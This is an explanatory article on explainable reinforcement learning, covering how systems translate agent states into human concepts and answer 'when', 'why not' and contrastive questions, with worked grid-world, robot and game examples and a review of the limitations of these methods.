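# Explaining reinforcement learning agents in words: human concepts, user questions and expected consequences

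## The agent, its environment and the questions people ask

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents understandable to people. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a video game, a warehouse or a simulated motorway, and adjusts its choices to collect more numerical reward over time. Training usually produces a table of numbers or a neural network, which a nurse or a warehouse worker cannot interpret. One family of methods explains the agent's behaviour in words. A person asks a question, and the system works out what the agent does and what is likely to follow, then answers in a sentence or two, in terms the person already uses.

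*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain the agent's general way of acting, a particular sequence of events, or a single choice. An explanation in words can address any of these.

### The grid world and its vocabulary

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid world, a board of square tiles on which the agent moves one tile at a time. The agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach a goal at the top right, with a forest, some traps and a monster in between. The traps and the monster are in one region of the board, and as soon as the agent enters that region, the monster starts moving towards it. The attempt fails if the agent steps on a trap or comes next to the monster.

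- State, s ∈ S: the information the agent has at one moment. Here it consists of the agent's coordinates (x, y) and whether a forest, trap or monster is on an adjacent tile.
- Action, a ∈ A: one of the moves open to the agent, here Up, Down, Left and Right.
- Reward, R(s, a): the number the agent receives for an action. Each step costs a little, a forest tile slightly more, and a trap or the monster a lot. The goal pays a large positive amount.
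- Transition model, T(s′ | s, a): the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Up nearly always moves the agent up, with a small chance of some other result.
- Policy, π(s) = a: the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Some policies involve chance, and then π(a | s) gives the probability of each action.
- Discount factor, 0 ≤ γ < 1: the weight that makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ times its face value.
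- Action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′): the total discounted reward to expect from taking a in s and following the policy from then on. The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the total to expect from s′ onwards.

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, consists of states, actions, rewards, a transition model and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

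If somebody asks why the agent goes up from its starting tile, the answer in the agent's own terms is that Q(s, Up) is higher than the other three action values, which is true but nearly useless. Van der Waa and colleagues describe the rewards only by rough size, so the figures in this example are invented: the reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −10 for hitting a trap, γ is 0.9, and the small penalties are zero. A safe route with the goal six steps away is worth 0.9⁶ × 10, or about 5.3. A short cut with two steps to go, which ends at the goal 83% of the time and in a trap the other 17%, is worth 0.9² × (8.3 − 1.7), which is also about 5.3. Most people would want to know which of these two routes the agent is on, and they cannot find out from the Q-value.

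The rewards don't help either. Traps and the monster carry the same large penalty, so a user who looked up the reward function would still not learn which danger the agent is avoiding. The coordinates in the state do not refer to monsters. The flags for adjacent tiles do refer to things a person would recognise, but they cover only one tile in each direction, so they don't explain the shape of a whole route.

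### What people ask

The systems in this literature answer roughly five kinds of question.

| Question | Example in the grid world | What the system has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| When do you do X? | When do you move up? | The states in which the policy picks that action |
| What do you do when Y? | What do you do next to the forest? | The actions the policy picks in states that fit the description |
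| Why didn't you do X? | Why didn't you move right just now? | How the present state differs from states in which the policy picks X |
| What will happen? | Where will this route take you? | The likely run of states and actions from here on |
| Why this and not that? | Why up and then right, and not right to the wall and then up? | The likely run under each course, and the difference between the two |

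Van der Waa and colleagues believe that people without training in the field mostly want to know what the agent expects to happen and whether that is good or bad. PolicyExplainer, the system in *Why? Why not? When?* (2021), instead answers the three questions in the paper's title. It answers them with pictures, which participants in its user study preferred to generated text.

There is less evidence on what people actually ask, and it does not favour "why" questions as strongly as the research does. For *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues had 20 experienced players watch a recorded match of the strategy game StarCraft II in pairs. They told the players that one side was an AI, although both were human professionals. Over 70% of the questions the players asked aloud were "what" questions about the state of the game, such as whether a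 scout had just died. "Why" and "why didn't" questions together made up 10%. *How the Experts Do It* (2017) classified 1,024 explanations by professional commentators and found that they also rarely answered "why" questions. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study by Lim and Dey, in which people demanded "why" explanations more often than any other kind, though only about 19% of the 250 participants did so. A live match may be a poor place to look for "why" questions, because answering one means connecting two moments in time while the game continues.

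For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots doing chores and collected 1,893 questions. The largest group, 21.4%, concerned details of how the robot carried out the task. When participants rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer the questions, why-questions had the second-lowest average. Questions about how the robot would cope with a hypothetical situation and how it makes sure its actions are correct were rated near the top. Novices asked more about simple facts, and people with robot experience asked more about difficult situations. Most of the videos were publicity demonstrations in which little goes wrong, which probably reduced interest in why-questions. Even so, the ratings suggest that questions about what will happen deserve a good deal of attention.

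The questions in the table also leave out habits, which are patterns across many choices. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays the song "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. No single choice is remarkable, but the habit needs explaining. They propose expressing a habit as a number computed from the policy and then asking why that number is high, but they have not yet built a method for answering that question.

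### Fact and foil

A why-question is harder to interpret than the others because people tend to leave half of it out. Miller's (2017) survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people who ask why something happened are asking "Why P rather than Q?" Using the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, Miller calls P, what happened, the fact and Q, what the questioner expected instead, the foil. The foil determines what counts as an answer. In Miller's example, someone asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" and is told "Because she was hot." This satisfies a questioner who expected her to leave the door closed. It doesn't satisfy one who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason for that too.

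In the grid world, van der Waa and colleagues have a user ask why the agent moves up and then right (the fact) instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up (the foil). "To reach the goal" doesn't answer the question, since both routes lead there. A good answer, called a contrastive explanation, describes something that happens on only one route, such as ending up next to the monster. It takes less work to produce than a full account because the system can leave out everything the two routes share. Miller notes that most AI systems that accept contrastive questions instead give two complete explanations and leave the person to find the difference.

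Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think that people also ask plain "why" out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. A more pressing problem for people building systems is that a questioner may have a foil in mind but not state it. Lipton showed that reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" amounts to asking for every cause of P, so this obvious default doesn't narrow the question.

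People can usually guess the foil, the alternative someone has in mind when they ask why something happened. For *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) wrote 15 short scenes, including one in which Sally opens a window, and asked one group of participants which alternative the questioner had in mind. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to the event, or what could have happened instead. The guesses correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next). So people seem to infer the foil from what looks surprising once they know the outcome. Among language models, Llama-3.1-70B picked the most common human answer in 12 of the 15 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two small models did so in 6 and 5, about what guessing among three options would give.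 Newer models may well do better. Besch and Gerstenberg advise that chatbot users may have to state the foil, and a system can avoid guessing by asking for it.

### Explaining one decision at a time

Work on explaining decisions in Markov decision processes predates most of this research. It began with planners, which are programs that calculate the best policy from a complete model supplied by a designer.

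Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, wanted to help train power-plant operators. A human expert had written explanations for an assistant program's recommendations, and each started from the variable that mattered most in the situation. The researchers looked for ways to find that variable automatically. One rule changes each variable in turn, keeping the rest fixed, and picks the one that can shift the value of the state, V(s), the most. Another picks the variable whose changes would most often alter the best action. In the grid world, either rule might pick the monster's position on one tile and the forest on another. On a sample of 30 plant states, the choices generally agreed with the expert's. In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, they then used the second rule to break ties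 in the first and matched the expert in all ten cases they tried. The text of the explanations came from a hand-built knowledge base of valves, components and actions, so moving to another domain meant building a new knowledge base.

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, did without the knowledge base and looked further ahead. For each state they calculate a frequency f(s), the expected number of visits under the best policy, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each frequency by the reward in that state and adding up the results gives the value of the policy:

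V(s₀) = Σ f(s) R(s, π(s))

The program can turn each term in the sum into a sentence of the form "This action is likely to lead to situation X about N times." Most terms are unnecessary, so the program sorts them by how much they support the action and keeps the smallest number that still proves it best. The total of the kept terms, plus the omitted terms counted at the lowest possible reward, must exceed the Q-value of every other action. In large problems, the program keeps the number of terms manageable by grouping all states that earn the same reward.

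The explanations were short. In a model that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands, none of the explanations for 382 random starting states needed more than 6 of the 19 possible terms. Their English was weaker. For example, in a model for choosing university courses, one explanation recommends a pair of courses because they lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times". Khan and colleagues showed 37 computer science students three such explanations each. In 59% of cases, the students understood them without further information. Students at first disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 of them. Most students (24 of 37) found explanations from human advisors easier to understand. Students also repeatedly asked "Why is action a better than action b?", which the system did not answer. Khan and colleagues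 added an answer by filling in the same sentences for the action the student preferred.

This work left several problems unsolved, at least for agents that learn. Both methods need a complete model, an optimal policy and variables with meaningful names, and a neural network trained on raw numbers may have none of these. Khan and colleagues' method also gives a sufficient explanation only for an optimal action, so it cannot explain a trained agent's foolish actions, which are the ones people most want explained. In Miller's terms it produces a justification, which shows that a decision is good and need not describe how the decision came about. Both methods also deal with one state at a time, so an operator cannot learn from either one when, in general, the agent closes the valve. The comparison with action b cannot cover a different route, because it changes a single move and then returns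 to the best policy.

### From question to sentence

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, took up the general questions. They had in mind people who work beside robots and who would learn little from the control code even if they could open it, above all when a statistical method produced the policy. Their system turns a question into an answer in four steps. Here they are for "When do you move up?":

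1. Identify the question. The system matches the wording to a question form it has stored, "When do you do X?", and fills in the action Up.
2. Find the relevant states. It collects the states in which the policy picks Up.
3. Summarise them. It looks for a short combination of predicates, yes-or-no tests such as "next to a trap", that fits these states and excludes the others.
4. Compose a sentence. It joins the phrases attached to those predicates, and might print "I move up when I am next to a wall and not next to a trap."

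These steps do not depend on how the policy was produced. Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on hand-written conditional rules, reinforcement learning with a table of values, and deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network.

The answer should be accurate, succinct and legible. An accurate answer to the question above covers all the states in which the agent moves up, and no others. A list of every such tile would be accurate but too long to use on a large board, so the answer must also be succinct. A legible answer uses terms the user understands. "When feature 7 exceeds 0.4" may be short and accurate, but it means nothing to the person who asked. These aims conflict in practice because the easiest way to shorten a description is to drop the exceptions, which may be the cases the user is worried about.

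Van der Waa and colleagues raise a different objection, that such a summary describes what the agent does but not why. They keep the translation into human concepts and add a simulation of what happens next.

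## Translating states and actions into human concepts

In Hayes and Shah's system, the translation starts with predicates, which are yes-or-no tests. Each predicate has one phrase for true and another for false, such as "next to a trap" and "not next to a trap". A predicate can be any binary classifier, whether a single line of code or a neural network trained on examples.

Hayes and Shah name three kinds of predicate: general, robot-specific and domain-specific. General predicates, such as whether the machine is moving, apply to almost any robot. Robot-specific predicates, such as whether the gripper is closed, depend on the robot's body, and domain-specific ones, such as whether a part still needs inspection, depend on the job. A developer can reuse general predicates in the next project but has to write new domain-specific ones for each job.

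A predicate doesn't have to exist in the agent's code or sensors. Even if a robot steers by camera pixels alone, a developer can add a test for "near the conveyor belt" that uses the robot's position in the building. An explanation may therefore mention things that played no part in the agent's choice.

### From a tile to a concept state

Van der Waa and colleagues use a function, k: S → C, to translate a raw state s into a concept state c, the list of predicate values. They adapted the idea from Sherstov and Stone, who in 2005 used a similar translation to help an agent apply what it had learned in one task to another.

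The grid world has five predicates. Suppose the agent is on tile (4, 6), with forest to its left, a trap above it and open floor on the other two sides.

| Predicate | Value at (4, 6) | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Next to forest | 1 | "next to the forest" |
| Next to wall | 0 | "not next to a wall" |
| Next to trap | 1 | "next to a trap" |
| Next to monster | 0 | "not next to the monster" |
| In forest | 0 | "not in the forest" |

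So k(s) = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and a program can print "I am next to the forest and next to a trap." The concept state omits the coordinates and which side the trap is on. The agent still learns only from the raw states and the original rewards, so the translation works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

A second function, t: C × A → Pr(O), takes a concept state and an action and gives the probability of each outcome in a list O. In the grid world, the outcomes are being at the goal, in a trap, next to the monster or in the forest. The developer can choose events that the reward function was meant to encourage or discourage, and labels each outcome as good or bad. The labels only affect the wording, such as which outcomes come after "but also". Traps and the monster share a penalty in the reward function but have separate names as outcomes.

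Because t takes the concept state as its input, it can be wrong about particular tiles. On (4, 6), moving up leads into the trap. A tile with the trap to the right can have the same concept state, but moving up from it is safe. If traps lay equally often on each side, t would put the chance of Up ending in a trap at about one in four, which is wrong for both tiles. The formula van der Waa and colleagues use to assemble an explanation gives t the raw state instead, which avoids this error, though they don't remark on the change.

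The missing directions also affect the paper's example question, about going right to the wall and then up. To simulate that route, the program checks a predicate called "RightWall", which is not one of the five. "Next to a wall" could not replace it, because the agent starts in a corner, already next to a wall, and would turn upwards at once.

### Naming actions

The grid world's actions already have names. For a robot, Hayes and Shah have programmers attach phrases to functions in the control code. When the robot runs a function called `grasp_part`, the system can record "pick up the part" together with the state at that moment.

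This approach fails when no single command corresponds to anything a person would name. A driving agent puts out an acceleration and a steering value many times a second, and only a long run of these values amounts to changing lanes. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, deal with this in AXIS, a system that uses a language model to explain the behaviour of simulated cars. AXIS groups the values into macro actions, each of which has a name and three other parts:

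- Applicability condition: what has to be true before the macro action can start. For a lane change, there must be no vehicles in the neighbouring lane.
- Action sequence: the steering and acceleration values that carry it out.
- Termination condition: what marks the end, here that the car is in the neighbouring lane.

The program names a stretch of recorded driving by checking it against the conditions for each macro action until one fits. The simulator runs at 20 steps a second, so two words replace the 100 pairs of numbers that record a five-second lane change.

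Gyevnár and colleagues tried two sets of macro actions. The low-level set assigns names such as "accelerate" and "turn left" just by comparing acceleration and steering with zero. The high-level set, written by hand, includes changing lanes and exiting right. The low-level names fit almost any driving but give little idea of its purpose. The high-level names make the purpose clearer, but they cover only manoeuvres that somebody thought of in advance. For example, a car that starts to change lanes and then swerves back never meets the termination condition for a lane change. In an analysis of three scenarios, the high-level names made explanations more correct for both language models tested, while the low-level names mainly helped the smaller one.

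### Where the concepts come from

In a small environment, a developer can write every predicate by hand. If the state records where the traps are, a program can check without error whether the agent is "next to a trap". For camera images or long lists of sensor readings, the developer needs trained classifiers. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest training them while the agent explores. This is convenient because the agent walks into traps much more often early in training than later, though each example still needs a label.

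A developer's list of concepts may not match the words users would choose, so Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, asked users for their own. Graduate students played two variants of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and described the concepts that seemed to matter for particular actions. Six participants supplied 25 different concepts for one variant, and seven supplied 38 for the other. The researchers kept 18 and 32 of these, mostly dropping ones that rarely came up in play, and trained a classifier for each one they kept.

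Sreedharan and colleagues use such concepts to build parts of a symbolic model, in which every action has a cost and a set of preconditions, facts that must hold for the action to work. One of their examples comes from the platform game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent jumps over a skull, and the user asks why it doesn't simply walk left. The program finds the answer by elimination:

1. It lists the concepts that are false in the state where walking left fails. Each one might be the missing precondition.
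2. It samples nearby states by taking random steps from points on the agent's route or the user's.
3. Whenever walking left works in a sampled state, it crosses out every candidate that is false there, since the action evidently did not need it.
4. It reports a candidate that survives, in this case that there must be no skull on the left.
5. If no candidate survives, it signals that the list of concepts is incomplete.

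Step 5 handles missing concepts, which many other systems don't detect. Without this step, a program that has no word for skulls would pick whichever available word fits best. For actions that are possible but wasteful, a similar search finds the lowest cost seen when certain concepts are present. The system can then report, for example, that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

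Sreedharan and colleagues also prove that an exact symbolic model always exists for a finite set of states and actions. Their proof gives each state its own concept, but a model built that way would be useless to a person. Accuracy alone is therefore easy to achieve. It is harder to find a few concepts that people recognise and that still separate the states that matter.

### Matching moves to sentences

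Another approach is to learn the link between states and whole sentences. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) starts with a stricter definition of a concept, as something that should come from human knowledge of the task, bear on the goal and apply to many states. In chess, "king safety" qualifies but "Knight in A4" does not. "Next to a wall" would probably fail too, because it is not clearly connected to reaching the goal.

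Their system trains two neural networks together. One turns a pair of successive states, which shows what the agent just did, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The other turns an explanation into an embedding of the same length. Training minimises

L = (1/N) Σ (‖state embedding − explanation embedding‖ − y)²

where N is the number of examples, the double bars stand for distance, and y is 0 if the explanation fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. A fitting explanation ends up close to its move, and a wrong one ends up about one unit away. To explain a new move, the program retrieves the nearest of a fixed set of sentences.

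Das and colleagues tested this on the board game Connect 4 and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. For Connect 4, they took 327,638 moves from an expert agent and paired each with its correct explanation and eight wrong ones. This produced about 2.9 million examples, compared with about 1.9 million for Lunar Lander. The program ranked the correct explanation first about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and almost always in Lunar Lander. In Connect 4, it had the most trouble with moves that block an opponent's win and with rows of three that the opponent has already blocked.

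The near-perfect score in Lunar Lander is less impressive than it looks. Of the 323,507 correctly labelled examples, all but 809 have an explanation that includes the same three reasons: the action moves the lander closer to the centre, reduces its speed and reduces its tilt. The program gives these reasons both for firing an engine and for doing nothing, so a user can't learn from them why the agent did one and not the other. In Connect 4, by contrast, 49% of the expert's moves matched no concept, and the program can only describe them as generic moves not tied to a strategy.

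The labels in both games came from rules the researchers had written, such as a check for three tokens in a row with an opposing token at the end. The networks therefore learned to reproduce something the researchers could already compute. The method would be more useful where nobody can write such rules, but people would then have to label the examples, and labeling hundreds of thousands by hand is a lot of work. Das and colleagues suggest crowdsourcing the labels or recording players as they think aloud.

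### Concepts that the agent learns

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 try to reduce this labour. *CDE* (2025) notes that earlier concept-based agents needed a fixed list of concepts in advance, and that a new environment may need a different list. LICORICE, one of those earlier agents, gets its labels from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. *CDE* also uses such a model, but treats its output as a noisy training signal because it may be inaccurate. The concepts in *CDE* are segmentation masks, which mark the area that an object covers in an image. Masks carry over to new environments more easily than a concept such as "next to a trap", but they only show where objects are.

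*Prism* (2026) derives its concepts from an agent's network instead of a human list. It first trains an ordinary agent, for example to play Go on a 7 × 7 board, and records the 128 numbers that the agent's network computes for each position. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the positions into groups with similar numbers. A new policy then learns to play from the group label alone. Each group is therefore a concept that determines the move, but it has no name. Someone has to look through the positions in the group to find one, and there may be no good name for them.

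Learned concepts can also stop reflecting what the agent observes. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), which concerns teams of agents, warns that without constraints the concepts may become arbitrary codes. To prevent this, it uses a second network that has to reconstruct the agent's observation from the concept. The code then retains information about the observation, but a person still has to put it into words.

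### States that share a concept state

Five yes-or-no predicates give 2⁵ = 32 possible concept states. In the grid world, an attempt ends as soon as the agent is next to the monster, so 16 of these states can only describe a finished attempt. On a ten-by-ten board, the other 16 would have to cover roughly 90 tiles where the agent still has a choice. The tiles would be spread unevenly across these states, because every open floor tile with nothing around it has the concept state (0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

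Tiles can share a code without harm as long as the agent does the same thing on all of them. Tile (4, 6), with forest to the left and a trap above, and tile (7, 3), with forest to the left and a trap to the right, both have the code (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose the agent moves right on (4, 6) and up on (7, 3), and a user asks when it moves up. An answer that includes "next to the forest and next to a trap" is an overstatement because it is false for (4, 6), while an answer that leaves this out is an understatement because it misses (7, 3). Hayes and Shah shorten their descriptions with Boolean minimisation, but no method of composing the sentence can help here, because k has already discarded the difference between the two tiles.

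The developer can add predicates. Giving a direction to each of the four "next to" predicates makes 17 predicates in all, which allows 2¹⁷, or 131,072, combinations. Most of these would never occur. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) used a list of 228 concepts for the video game Pong. That list allows 2²²⁸ combinations, but an agent that played for 200,000 steps encountered only 1,951. The main drawback of extra predicates is that they make the descriptions longer and harder to follow.

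Raman and colleagues propose a rule for choosing which ones to keep. A concept is relevant to decisions if removing it would merge states that need different actions. They measure how different two states are by the action value on which they disagree most:

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error, ε, is the largest D between any two states that share a code. With the invented rewards from the earlier example, moving up from (4, 6) into the trap is worth 0.9 × −10 = −9. If moving up from (7, 3) starts a safe route worth 5.3, D between the two states is at least 14.3. Two tiles of open floor at similar distances from the goal would have a D close to zero, so they don't need a predicate to separate them.

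One algorithm chooses a fixed number of concepts from a longer list to minimize the total difference between states that have the same values for all the chosen concepts. In MiniGrid, where the agent fetches a key to open a door, it chose 11 of 44 concepts, including three about the direction the agent was facing. Two simpler selection methods chose none of those three.

Raman and colleagues study agents that see only the concepts, so merging states lowers their reward. The loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9 this bound is 200ε, which is at least 2,860 in the grid example, where no route is worth more than 10. The bound is more useful as a reason to keep ε small than as an estimate of the loss, which can still be large in practice. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, agents restricted to two concepts never scored above 38 on a scale from 0 to 100. Van der Waa and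 colleagues' agent would lose no reward because it acts on the raw state, but its explanations would be wrong in the same places.

### Arbitrary thresholds and classifier errors

Many predicates turn a continuous number into a yes or no, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. Das and colleagues shorten the Lunar Lander explanations by mentioning sideways position only when it exceeds 0.15 and tilt only when it is above 0.01 or below −0.05. An expert chose these values by watching a trained agent and noting when it began to correct itself. The researchers checked how many concepts other cut-offs would remove and found that theirs lay near the point where that number levels off. They did not test whether other cut-offs would have helped users more. Raman and colleagues also set cut-offs by hand, for an agent that chooses insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient.

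Trained classifiers also make mistakes, and the more predicates there are, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If five predicates are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole concept state is right only 77% of the time. At 85% each, this falls to 44%. Raman and colleagues calculate that two states differing in one concept still look different with probability δ² + (1 − δ)², where δ is the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier must be either right about both or wrong about both. This probability is about 90% when accuracy is 95%, and about 75% when accuracy is 85%. In CartPole, agents with 85% accurate classifiers scored no more than 43, while agents using three concepts at 95% accuracy reached 77.

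Concept classifiers can be accurate on average and still cause serious errors. Raman and colleagues prove that if an adversary could choose where the errors fall, misclassifying one state per concept would be enough to merge the two most different states. Sreedharan and colleagues' classifiers for *Montezuma's Revenge* averaged 99.72% accuracy, but some of the less accurate ones failed to detect a concept that was present, and the search then eliminated the correct precondition. Because a single miss is enough to eliminate it, even low error rates matter in a long search. If a classifier misses a concept in 0.5% of states, independently each time, a search through 500 states in which the action works will eliminate the correct precondition 92% of the time.

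They replaced the crossing-out with probabilities. Each time the action works and a candidate concept is present, the chance that the concept is a precondition goes up. Ignoring classifier error, the updated chance is

P(precondition | present) = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) f)

where p₀ is the chance before the observation and f is how often the concept is present in general. Starting from 0.5, one observation raises the chance to 0.83 for a concept present in 20% of states, but only to 0.503 for one present in 99%. Something that is nearly always true, such as not being on a rope, will be true when the action works whether or not it is needed.

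With this change, the search found the right precondition in all four *Montezuma's Revenge* cases. Its average confidence was about 0.50 in three of them and 0.86 in the fourth, so a system that required 90% confidence before answering would have given no answer in any of them.

### Concepts the agent does not use

A sentence can fit every recorded action and still describe the agent wrongly. Suppose the agent has learned to move up whenever its x-coordinate is 1, the leftmost column. All those tiles are next to a wall, so "I move up when I am next to a wall on my left" matches its behaviour. If a wall is then added in the middle of the board, a user who believed the sentence will expect the agent to move up when that wall is on its left, but the agent may do something else.

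Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily reinforce the user's existing beliefs about the task. The preconditions in these explanations are facts about the game, found by trying actions in a simulator. The skull blocks the way whether or not the agent's network responds to skulls. The explanation shows why the user's alternative would fail, which may be all the user wants, but it isn't evidence of how the agent chose its action.

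Using the concepts in training can bring an agent closer to its explanations. Das and colleagues gave a Connect 4 agent extra reward for moves that matched a concept, and it needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach a similar win rate, even though the program had chosen the wrong explanation for 13.9% of moves. The trained agent still picks its moves from the raw board rather than from the concepts.

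The agents that Raman and colleagues study depend on the concepts, because one network predicts them and the policy receives only these predictions. A person can correct a wrong concept and the agent may then act differently, which is impossible when the translation is only added afterwards. In CartPole, correcting half of the concepts raised the reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. The policy receives each prediction as a raw score, without rounding to yes or no, so it can also respond to how confident each prediction is, which a sentence made of predicates does not mention.

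## Answering "when", "what" and "why not" from the agent's recorded choices

Hayes and Shah's system answers questions from a record of the agent's past actions. It logs the annotated functions as the agent runs them and counts how often the agent took each action in each concept state. These counts form what they call a behavioural model. The type of controller makes no difference because the answers come from this model, not from the controller itself.

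Four algorithms use the model. Algorithm 1 turns a set of concept states into a sentence. The other three identify which states a question is about and pass them to Algorithm 1.

### Turning a set of states into a sentence

Algorithm 1 takes a list of target states, which the sentence should cover, and a list of non-target states, which it should exclude. Finding the shortest combination of predicates that does both is a standard problem in circuit design, called Boolean minimisation, and the system solves it with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm from the 1950s:

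1. Write each target state as a row of ones and zeros.
2. Merge any two rows that differ in a single position, and put a dash there, because that predicate makes no difference.
3. Repeat with the merged rows until no two can merge.
4. Choose the smallest set of the remaining rows that covers every target state.
5. Replace the digits with phrases, using "and" within a row and "or" between rows.

Hayes and Shah's example has two predicates, C1 and C2:

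C1¬C2 + ¬C1¬C2 = ¬C2

Here ¬ means "not", the plus sign means "or", and terms written side by side must both hold. Suppose C1 is "next to a wall" and C2 is "next to a trap". The agent acts when it is next to a wall but not a trap, and also when it is next to neither. The rows 10 and 00 merge into –0, and the sentence becomes "when I am not next to a trap."

### Combinations the agent has never met

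The log rarely contains every combination of predicate values, so the algorithm needs a rule for the missing ones. For example, a robot that inspects parts arriving on a feed might have three predicates: the feed is on, a part is detected, and the part is reachable. Its log might show that it inspects in state 111 but not in 110, 100 or 000, and contain none of the other four combinations.

| Rule for unseen combinations | What happens to 111 | Answer to "When do you inspect?" |
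|---|---|---|
| They may count either way | It merges with 011, 101 and 001 into ––1 | "When the part is reachable." |
| They count as "no" | It has nothing to merge with | "When the feed is on, a part is detected and the part is reachable." |

Both answers fit the log perfectly, but they lead to different predictions. If somebody switches off the feed while a detected part is within reach (state 011), a worker who heard the short answer will expect the robot to inspect the part, while one who heard the long answer will expect the arm to stay still and may put a hand in. The log supports neither expectation, and a more careful system could add that it has never observed a reachable part with the feed off.

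Engineers call combinations that may count either way "don't-cares". In a circuit, these are usually inputs that cannot occur, so either value is harmless. Some combinations of predicates are also impossible. Iucci (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, applied the four algorithms to a simulated warehouse robot with six predicates. Three give the zone of the nearest obstacle (critical, warning or safe), and three give the robot's speed (slow, medium or fast). Exactly one predicate in each group is true at a time, so only 9 of the 64 combinations can occur. The three critical-zone states have the codes 100 100, 100 010 and 100 001. No two of these differ in only one position, so the algorithm can merge them into "the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone" only if it can also use the impossible codes in between.

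Nobody can tell from a log whether a missing combination is impossible or just hasn't happened yet. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) adapted the method for teams of robots. They give the minimiser one list of states to cover and one to exclude, and leave all other states unspecified. This keeps the answers short, but they also apply to situations for which there is no evidence.

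### From the question to the states

Algorithm 2 answers "When do you stop?" by finding the dominant action in each concept state, which is the action the agent took most often there. It marks the states where stopping is dominant as targets and the rest as non-targets. For Iucci's robot, stopping is dominant in the three critical-zone states, so the answer is that the robot stops when the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone.

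Algorithm 3 answers "Why didn't you slow down?" It finds recorded states near the present one in which the agent does slow down, and reports how the present state differs from them. Nearby states make sense here because a distant one would differ in many ways irrelevant to the question. Iucci's version uses all the states in which slowing down is dominant. In one example, the robot is moving at medium speed with the nearest obstacle in the safe zone, and it speeds up. The system replies that it did not slow down because the obstacle is in the safe zone, and adds the general rule that it slows down when an obstacle is in the warning zone.

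Algorithm 4 answers "What will you do when you are moving fast?" by collecting every recorded state that fits the description, looking up the dominant action in each, and grouping the states by action. Algorithm 1 then describes each group, omitting what the user has already specified. Iucci's robot will stop, slow down or speed up, depending on whether the nearest obstacle is in the critical, warning or safe zone. If the user specifies nothing, the algorithm describes the entire policy, which takes four sentences for this robot.

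### The three case studies

In Hayes and Shah's tests, the table-based learner made deliveries on a 4 × 4 grid, the neural network played CartPole, and the hand-written rules controlled an inspection robot. The delivery test used nine predicates and 250 observed actions, the CartPole test used ten predicates, and the robot test used six.

The treatment of missing combinations matters even in the delivery agent's tiny world. Nine predicates allow 512 combinations, and the 250 actions in the log can cover at most 250 of them. Many of the rest are presumably impossible, but the log isn't enough to tell how many.

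Hayes and Shah compared the generated descriptions with an expert's. This is a reasonable check on content, because an expert who knows the controller can tell whether a description states the conditions correctly. It can't show whether a newcomer would understand the description or act on it correctly. Hayes and Shah say in the abstract that the system helps non-experts diagnose faults, but the paper has no user study.

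They also planted a fault and used the system's answers to diagnose it. Suppose, for example, that the three-predicate robot's camera fails while a part is lying in front of it. The robot detects nothing and treats nothing as reachable, so its state is 100. A worker asks why it didn't inspect the part. If the robot answers that it has not detected one, the worker, who can see the part, will suspect the camera without needing to know the code.

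However, the diagnosis depends on which difference the system reports. States 100 and 111 differ in two predicates, and either is enough to separate them. Boolean minimisation keeps only one, and either would give an equally short sentence. If the system chooses "because the part is not reachable", the worker may push the part closer and wait. Listing every difference between the two states would be safer for finding faults, though the answer would be longer.

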